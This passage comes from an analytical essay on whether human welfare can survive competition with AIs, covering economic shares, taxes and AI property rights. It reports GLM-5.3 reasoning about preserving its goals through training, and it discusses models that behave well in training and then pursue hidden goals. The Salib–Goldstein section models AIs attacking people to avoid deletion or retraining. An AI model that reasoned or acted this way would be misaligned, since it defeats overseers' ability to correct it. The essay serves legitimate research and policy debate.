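Bostrom uses "outcompeted" in two senses: beings that enjoy life might lose all their resources and die out, or they might keep their numbers while owning an ever smaller share of the world. The generous group in the growth example is outcompeted only in the second sense. Bostrom questions whether beings that enjoy life could hold off their competitors forever, but he does not predict that they will fail. His stated aim in the essay is to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good.

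Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* argues that human labour will not stay competitive but human values might, just as parents can hire a guard stronger than themselves to protect their children. Some competition also harms every competitor. Both sides in an arms race, for example, would rather spend less, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that they can agree to.

Bargaining cannot help against what Carlsmith calls locusts, which want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. A paperclip maker that reaches a new galaxy wants to keep most of it for paperclips, while a locust would burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The paperclip maker might accept a truce in which neither side burned galaxies, but the locust would have no reason to, because it wants to burn them. Carlsmith also mentions milder handicaps for good agents, which may refuse to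 lie, have frail humans to protect, and stop to reflect while others rush ahead.

Locusts are an extreme case, chosen because no other goal could beat them in a race. An audience member pointed out that the strategy-stealing assumption might also fail in favour of good values. Carlsmith partly agreed, since it is a little unfair to search all possible goals for one that wins. But Carlsmith also expects competition to push ordinary agents some way towards locust-like goals, because agents that value power for its own sake tend to gain more of it.

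Another reply, made in Millidge's *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), is that people's values are not arbitrary but came from the harsh competition that shaped all life. Something similar might emerge among AIs. This refutes the claim that competition always destroys what people value. But Bostrom observes that people no longer want what evolution would now favour. Couples in rich countries, for example, have far fewer children than they could support, and few people donate as much sperm or as many eggs as they can. Competition gave people a love of leisure under past conditions, but that is a weak reason to expect it to do the same for minds that can copy themselves in a second.

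Carlsmith suggests that even a locust world might contain some good. Locusts would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and defeat rivals, and consciousness might come with intelligence. That would console someone who cares about the universe as a whole, but it would not provide for people on Earth.

### Holding rivals back

AIs that favour humans may have to compete for growth only until every planet and star has an owner. After that, a rival can grow only by acquiring what others own. If property is secure, the group that favours humans can keep its share indefinitely by never selling its assets, and it could spend all the income from them on people. In the interest-rate example, the group's share shrinks only because it keeps selling assets.

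Property may be easier to secure in space than on Earth. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that space warfare favours the defender, because the distances are so great that whoever reaches a resource first can guard it with a small fraction of what it yields. Ignoring locusts would then lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. The same reader accepts that the most productive structures in space may be easy targets, and that some weapons might destroy everything in a region without capturing it. Even if defenders have the advantage, the generous group keeps only what it owns when the race for territory ends. Distance also offers less protection on Earth, where people live.

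A dominant coalition could go further and tax its rivals. If both groups in the growth example paid 2% of their wealth each year towards people's upkeep, their shares would stay equal and people would get twice as much in the first year. But the coalition would have to impose the tax while it was still dominant. If it starts with 60% of all wealth, gives away 2% a year and does not tax rivals that give nothing, it loses its majority in about 20 years.

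It could also forbid some rivals from existing. Bostrom argues that if unrestrained evolution leads somewhere terrible, only a singleton could prevent that outcome, by changing which kinds of agent prosper. Carlsmith likewise thinks the best futures probably require substantial limits on competition, at least from locusts.

Carlsmith finds this remedy frightening too. A power strong enough to stop every dangerous rival could become a tyranny or prevent people from discovering anything new. It would also have to watch for conflict and changing values within itself. People might support such a power hoping for the best version and get a much worse one.

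David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that someone has to pay for such policing every year, however rarely a rival misbehaves. If two groups start with equal wealth and only one spends 0.5% of its wealth each year on policing, its share of their combined wealth falls to 38% after a century and 7.5% after five centuries. The group doing the policing would gradually become too weak to continue. If every group paid in proportion to its wealth, the expense would not change anyone's share, but each group would gain by evading payment. A coalition of AIs that can inspect one another's code might collect such a tax more reliably than human governments do, though rivals outside its reach would still pay nothing.

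### Passing values on to successors

A group that favours humans can also lose its share through succession. Its AIs will build more capable AIs to replace them, and some of the new ones may not care about people. If 1% of the group's wealth passes to such successors each year, a group that starts with half of all wealth has 18% after a century, even if it never spends anything on people. A group that saves first and spends on people later therefore also risks its savings belonging to an indifferent AI by the time the payments are due.

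Values can drift in the other direction too. If 0.1% of the indifferent AIs' wealth also passes each year to successors that care about people, the share held by AIs that favour humans stops falling at about 9%. If drift is equally fast both ways, it stays at 50%. We know very little about the real rates, but in the long run they could matter more than the groups' starting shares.

There is some reason to expect AIs' values to persist. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that AI companies' choices about model behaviour will have a large influence on later and more powerful models, even though the companies treat their rules as provisional. OpenAI, for instance, writes its rules for the next three months at most. The "Sydney" character spread to other companies' models, which suggests one way this influence could work, and also that accidental traits may last as long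 as intended ones.

Models may also try to preserve their own values. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from standard behavioural tests in which GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally considered how its actions would shape future models. It reasoned, for example, that if it misbehaved now, training might make the misbehaviour more common later. Sometimes it also based its decisions partly on what kind of agent it wanted to be in future. Højmark and Newman, who work at Apollo Research, had not tried to elicit such reasoning, and it appeared in tests that did not mention training or later models.

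In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to think it was protecting goals that its developers shared. The best guess is that this habit grew out of the model's attempts during training to work out what would earn a reward. An AI that favours humans and reasoned this way might help to keep its successors friendly. But the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A misaligned model could behave well during training to keep its goals from being changed, then pursue them after its release. The examples show that a model can think about protecting its goals without being prompted to, but not that it can succeed.

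Training is also a kind of competition among traits, since it strengthens whichever ones score well. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. If so, concern for people would survive repeated rounds of training only if it helped an AI score well across many tasks, or at least didn't get in the way.

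A careful group could test each new generation of AIs before trusting it with any wealth, but Carlsmith notes that agents that do not care what their successors value can skip this work. If wealth grows 30% a year, a group that stopped growing for one month each year to test its successors would fall behind a group that didn't by about 2.2% a year, slightly faster than if it gave 2% of its wealth to people each year.

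## Living from capital, taxes and property law

Retired people with good pensions live well without working or relying on anyone's goodwill. Perhaps everyone could live this way after AIs take over production. People would need no goodwill from AIs, the argument goes, as long as people own the assets and the law holds. Both conditions are hard to meet, because most people own very little and somebody has to enforce the law.

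### Labour's share and the human share

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, or "compute". Some work is a bottleneck, likely including energy production and logistics, and the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Growth can continue without more of the other, supplementary work, which may include hospitality and live performance. As compute becomes abundant, computers take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay with people because automating it isn't worth the compute.

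If all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute needed to replicate all human work, and A is output per unit of compute. Employers won't pay a person more than the cost of the compute that could replace them, so wages total AH and labour's share of income is H / (Q + H). If H is 100 and Q grows from 100 to 9,900, output grows 50-fold and labour's share falls from 50% to 1%, but wages stay the same.

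Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all computers together perform about 10²¹ and might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. If replicating a person takes as much compute as a brain uses, labour's share would be less than one part in 10²⁶ once computers reached that level.

Total wages in Restrepo's model never fall below their level before AI, because workers could always withdraw and produce as they did before. This fails if they also need land that AIs can outbid them for. He accepts this, but expects AI to expand the supply of land and energy too.

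The human share can be 100% even when the labour share is near zero. If people own all the compute and decide how to use what it earns, the whole economy still serves them, but they receive dividends instead of wages.

Current statistics need the same care. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income. (The figure leaves out what self-employed people earn, which is one reason it is lower than the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues use.)

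The half of income that does not go to labour includes profits, rent, interest and the earnings of the self-employed. Nearly all of it goes to people, to companies that people control or to governments, so the size of this half does not show that AIs control it. Labour's share can also fall for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as weaker competition between employers. To tell whether AIs had gained economic control, we would need to know whether shareholders could still change what companies do with their profits.

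### Who owns the capital

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, consider who would receive the income that no longer goes to workers. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless taxes or disasters interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past because, as the rich accumulated more capital, each unit earned less and workers became more valuable. Extra hammers are of little use without more people to swing them. Full automation would remove this correction, because robots could use the extra hammers.

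Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything.

| What the coefficient measures | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| US income today, before redistribution | 0.42 |
| The most unequal national income on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| US wealth today | 0.75 |
| US ownership of publicly traded shares | Over 0.9 |
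| US income after full automation, if all wealth were in one index fund | About 0.75 |
| Trammell and Patel's example of where income might settle otherwise | 0.95 |

An index fund holds shares in a whole market, so its owners gain if AI makes companies more productive, whichever companies succeed. But their gains depend on how much they invested. If the fund's value rises 50-fold, $10,000 becomes $500,000, but people without shares gain nothing from it. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% had no shares in 2022. Poorer Americans with some wealth hold about half of it in housing, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to an automated economy.

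A fund of public companies would also miss some of the fastest-growing firms, which are private. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Usually only founders, early employees and large investors can buy into them. If rich people earn higher returns and save more of those returns, their share of wealth keeps growing.

The gap between countries may widen too. Poor countries have caught up partly by importing machines and know-how that make their workers more productive, but this helps them little once machines can run without workers. Some could live on income from natural resources, but that is only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries.

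Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) objects that a labour share of zero is a limiting case. Better AI makes older equipment obsolete, so investors need a high return to replace it. If equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want another 3%, capital accumulates without limit only if each additional machine earns over 33% a year. Otherwise, accumulation eventually stops, perhaps with 70% or 80% of income going to capital.

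The difference matters a great deal to workers, because in an economy 50 times as large as today's, a labour share of 20% would be ten times today's entire output. But the objection shows only that labour's share might stop falling at a comfortable level, not that it will, and high total labour income would not help people who could not find work.

### What a 1% tax would yield

People without capital or wages could live on taxes. If output per person were 50 times today's, a 1% tax on output would raise as much per person as a 50% tax would now. With world output currently about $14,000 a person, that is $7,000 a year for every adult and child, nearly ten times subsistence at $2 a day. At 30% annual growth, the economy would reach that size in about 15 years.

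Governments would therefore have ample resources to support everyone if they could keep food and housing affordable. The limit would be their willingness and ability to collect taxes.

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) recommend different taxes for two stages. In the first, when labour earns little but people still consume most of what the economy produces, they favour a consumption tax. At a constant rate, it takes the same fraction of spending whenever people spend, so it doesn't discourage saving.

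In the second stage, AIs spend much of the output on their own goals, and a tax on human consumption would not reach that spending. Korinek and Lockwood therefore propose taxing the AIs' capital. They treat the choice of rate as a harvesting problem, because a higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow. If people have log utility, the best rate is 1 − β, where β is their discount factor. Economists often put β at about 0.96, which gives a rate of about 4%.

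Suppose AIs own 100 units of capital, which produce 25 units a year, and the AIs are as patient as people. In the model, they spend 5 units on their own goals, which leaves 120 of the 125. The 4% tax gives people 4.8 units, and the other 115.2 become next year's capital. People receive about 19% of output each year, and their consumption grows by 15% a year, although they own nothing and do no work.

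The best rate is higher if people value additional wealth less. With θ = 2, it is about 11%, which gives people about half of output. They get 2.6 times as much in the first year as under the 4% tax, but the capital grows by only 7% a year, so after about 14 years the lower tax would give them more each year.

This result is encouraging about resources, but the model assumes that an AI that owns everything can't evade the tax, move its capital or overthrow the government. Korinek and Lockwood's tax rate is therefore best read as advice to a government that has already solved the problem of controlling AIs.

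Taxing capital too early could also hurt workers. Economic Forces argues that savers insist on a certain return after tax. If they want 5% and the government takes half, capital has to earn 10% before tax, so companies build fewer machines and wages fall. While most people live on wages, this is a good objection to the global capital tax that Trammell and Patel favour. It stops being one when wages hardly matter, which is also when Korinek and Lockwood would start relying on such a tax.

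Moving capital abroad could become easier as well. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one country raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the second country would have twice as much of the capital as the first after around a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. A country that attracted enough capital might soon be too powerful for the others to punish.

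Trammell and Patel nevertheless think redistribution could become easier while democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also favour a tax-funded basic income if capital owners come to receive all income. Governments could act sooner by buying shares in AI companies for the public or giving shares to every citizen. That would help people with no savings without requiring a new tax on AIs later.

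Timing may be the hardest part of reform. Weinzierl (2025) observes in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that income taxes, value added taxes and the welfare state were all responses to major economic changes, and that some came late. If a government acts too late this time, AIs or the few people who own them might be able to refuse to pay taxes.

### What transfers cannot replace

Even a government that can collect the money may not be able to achieve the outcome it wants by redistributing it. The second welfare theorem of economics gives conditions under which a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) lists seven conditions that this method needs in an economy with superintelligent AIs. Three of them directly affect whether people could live well on transfers.

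- The law must protect any right that no amount of goods could replace. For some people, a say in how they are governed might be such a right. A larger pension would not make up for losing it.
- AIs must not manipulate what people want after they receive the money and before they spend it. If an AI companion persuades people to spend their rent on gifts for it, their choices no longer show what is good for them.
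- Institutions must be able to tell real compliance from an imitation. An AI-run clinic might submit perfect accounts for treatment that does its patients no good.

The other conditions deal with matters such as whose welfare counts and AIs that copy or rewrite themselves. Perrier proves only that the usual method needs all seven, so another policy might still work if one condition failed. The conditions still show why the tax arithmetic is incomplete. A transfer can make the human share large while an AI decides what people want, or what they actually get for their money.

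### How rights for AIs might prevent a war

Taxes and dividends also depend on AIs choosing not to fight. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law makes a fight more likely. Because an AI is legally property, its owner may delete or retrain it at any time. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has good reason to do so, and the AI has good reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein assume moderately powerful AIs, which might win a war but could not be sure of winning.

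Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. Shutting down or retraining the AIs counts as an attack by people.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs get 1,000, people get 1,000 | AIs get 5,000, people get 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs get 0, people get 5,000 | AIs get 3,000, people get 3,000 |

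Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it stays peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't help, because they already expect people to shut them down.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose people still make the AIs work for them, but the law secures the AIs 1,500 and leaves people 3,500. The AIs would rather obey than rebel and get 1,000, and people would rather keep this arrangement than leave the AIs alone and get 3,000. But the arrangement is fragile. If a successful attack on a peaceful opponent brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, people cannot give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. People could also repeal the right whenever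 it became burdensome, and the AIs would know that.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. A buyer and a seller who cannot enforce a deal will not trust each other to perform, and in their example each gets a payoff of 1, compared with 3 if a court will enforce the deal. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. It would also need property rights, because otherwise its owner could confiscate the computing time.

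A contract not to go to war would be useless, since the winner could destroy the courts, but ordinary trade can still make war less attractive. Suppose that peace allows n trades, each worth 2 to each side, in the same units as the first table. Peace is then worth 3,000 + 2n to each side, while attacking a peaceful opponent still brings 5,000. Peace is the better choice once n is above 1,000, and Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts. However, a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by waiting, so trade prevents war only if each side also believes that the other will keep the peace.

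People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage could keep human labour valuable for a long time, but this is doubtful if AIs can build another machine for less than it costs to support a person. They accept that a sufficiently powerful AI might need nothing from people and be able to attack them safely. Their proposal could therefore make the transition safer without protecting people afterwards.

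### Fear of being next

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* argues for similar rights for AIs, on grounds that would still apply if human labour were worthless. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth, and Alaska could not stop them. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that people everywhere would then fear for their own property and stop working and investing. If AIs owned property under the same law as people, they would have a similar reason to leave human property alone.

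Whether fear of a later seizure would deter AIs from taking people's wealth depends on how likely that seizure is and how much people own. Suppose people own a fraction h of all wealth, and the AIs consider taking it and dividing it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth would grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − h), but each would then face a probability p of losing everything in a later seizure. Its expected wealth would be (1 − p) / (1 − h) times what it was, so taking people's wealth pays only if p is less than h.

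If people own half of everything, AIs that care only about expected wealth would try to seize that half whenever their risk of losing everything was below 50%. If people own 1%, a 2% risk is enough to deter them. A small human share may therefore be easier to protect than a large one. Seizure would also damage the economy, which would further deter them. Assadi points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, seized crops and banned private trade, but had to retreat as the economy collapsed.

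The argument depends on p, which could be close to zero if the AIs could agree on a rule that clearly excluded people and nobody else. Assadi considers three such rules:

- A single superintelligence owns everything. It would have no other AIs to worry about, so Assadi accepts that the argument fails in this case.
- Only agents with superhuman skill at coordination have property rights. Assadi replies that AIs will differ in this skill, so many would have to wonder which side of the line they were on. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it does not take his property.
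- Only AIs have property rights. Assadi replies that most possible divisions of the world never lead to war, and that people and AIs may work together in mixed groups. Denying rights to AIs would make this division more obvious.

Britain conquered India but did not confiscate everything, and some Indian royal houses kept lands until 1948. This shows that conquerors sometimes let much weaker people keep property. It is weaker evidence that the fear of being expropriated next protects property, because the British also found local rulers useful for governing the country, whereas an AI might have no such use for people.

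The removal of the Cherokee is evidence for the other side. They had treaties with the United States and had taken up modern farming, as Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged. Under Andrew Jackson, the government still took their land and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was bad policy even for white Americans, because other tribes became less willing to trust American offers and the wars that followed were costly. But white farmers did not conclude that the government would take their land next. The distinction between the two groups was clear enough that white farmers' property stayed secure while the Cherokee lost nearly everything.

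The Cherokee case counts against both arguments for AI rights, because neither trade and treaties nor a general respect for property prevented the seizure of Cherokee land. People would be safer if AIs differed widely from one another and owned things jointly with people, since any rule that excluded people would then threaten some AIs too.

Giving AIs property rights would also remove a protection for people. One of Korinek's three ways for people to survive competition with machines was to own everything scarce while AIs had no property rights. If AIs could own things, peace would be more likely, but a patient AI could legally buy much of the economy. Assadi sees a benefit in letting AIs keep their wages, because companies would recover their training costs only from AIs that chose to repay them, and so would have a commercial reason to make AIs that wanted to repay.

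### AIs that obey the law without caring

Suppose AIs give no weight to human welfare but always obey the law, so they pay taxes, honour contracts and respect other people's property. A 1% tax in an economy 50 times as large as today's could then support people as well as an AI that cared about them just enough to give them 1% of output. In that case, nobody would have to teach AIs what makes a human life go well, as long as they obeyed the law.

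But an AI can obey the law and still leave shareholders with very little. Kulveit points out that collecting money in someone's name does not give that person control of it, which is a reason to doubt that index funds would be enough. An AI-run company could reinvest all its profits and also issue new shares. If a fund owns 10% of a company, and the company doubles its number of shares by selling new ones cheaply to another AI-run firm, the fund is left with 5%. Shareholders could vote against this or sue, but only if they understood what was happening and could find managers who would act differently.

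People might also sell their shares to AIs, as they might sell their land, and leave their children with neither an inheritance nor wages. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their wealth. This would protect later generations but restrict what people can do with their own property.

People without capital would depend entirely on the tax, and so on a state that might no longer need them. An AI that obeys whatever law is in force would pay the tax while it was law and stop if it were repealed. It could also legally lobby for the repeal, fund the campaign and draft the bill. To protect people, AIs would have to refuse, besides obeying the law, to help remove certain protections without people's informed consent, which is already a limited form of concern for people.

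If some AIs obeyed the law and others did not, the law-abiding ones would have to be strong enough to make the others comply. Even if people did not need charity from the law-abiding AIs, they would need them to fund courts and police, while rival AIs could spend comparable resources on growth.
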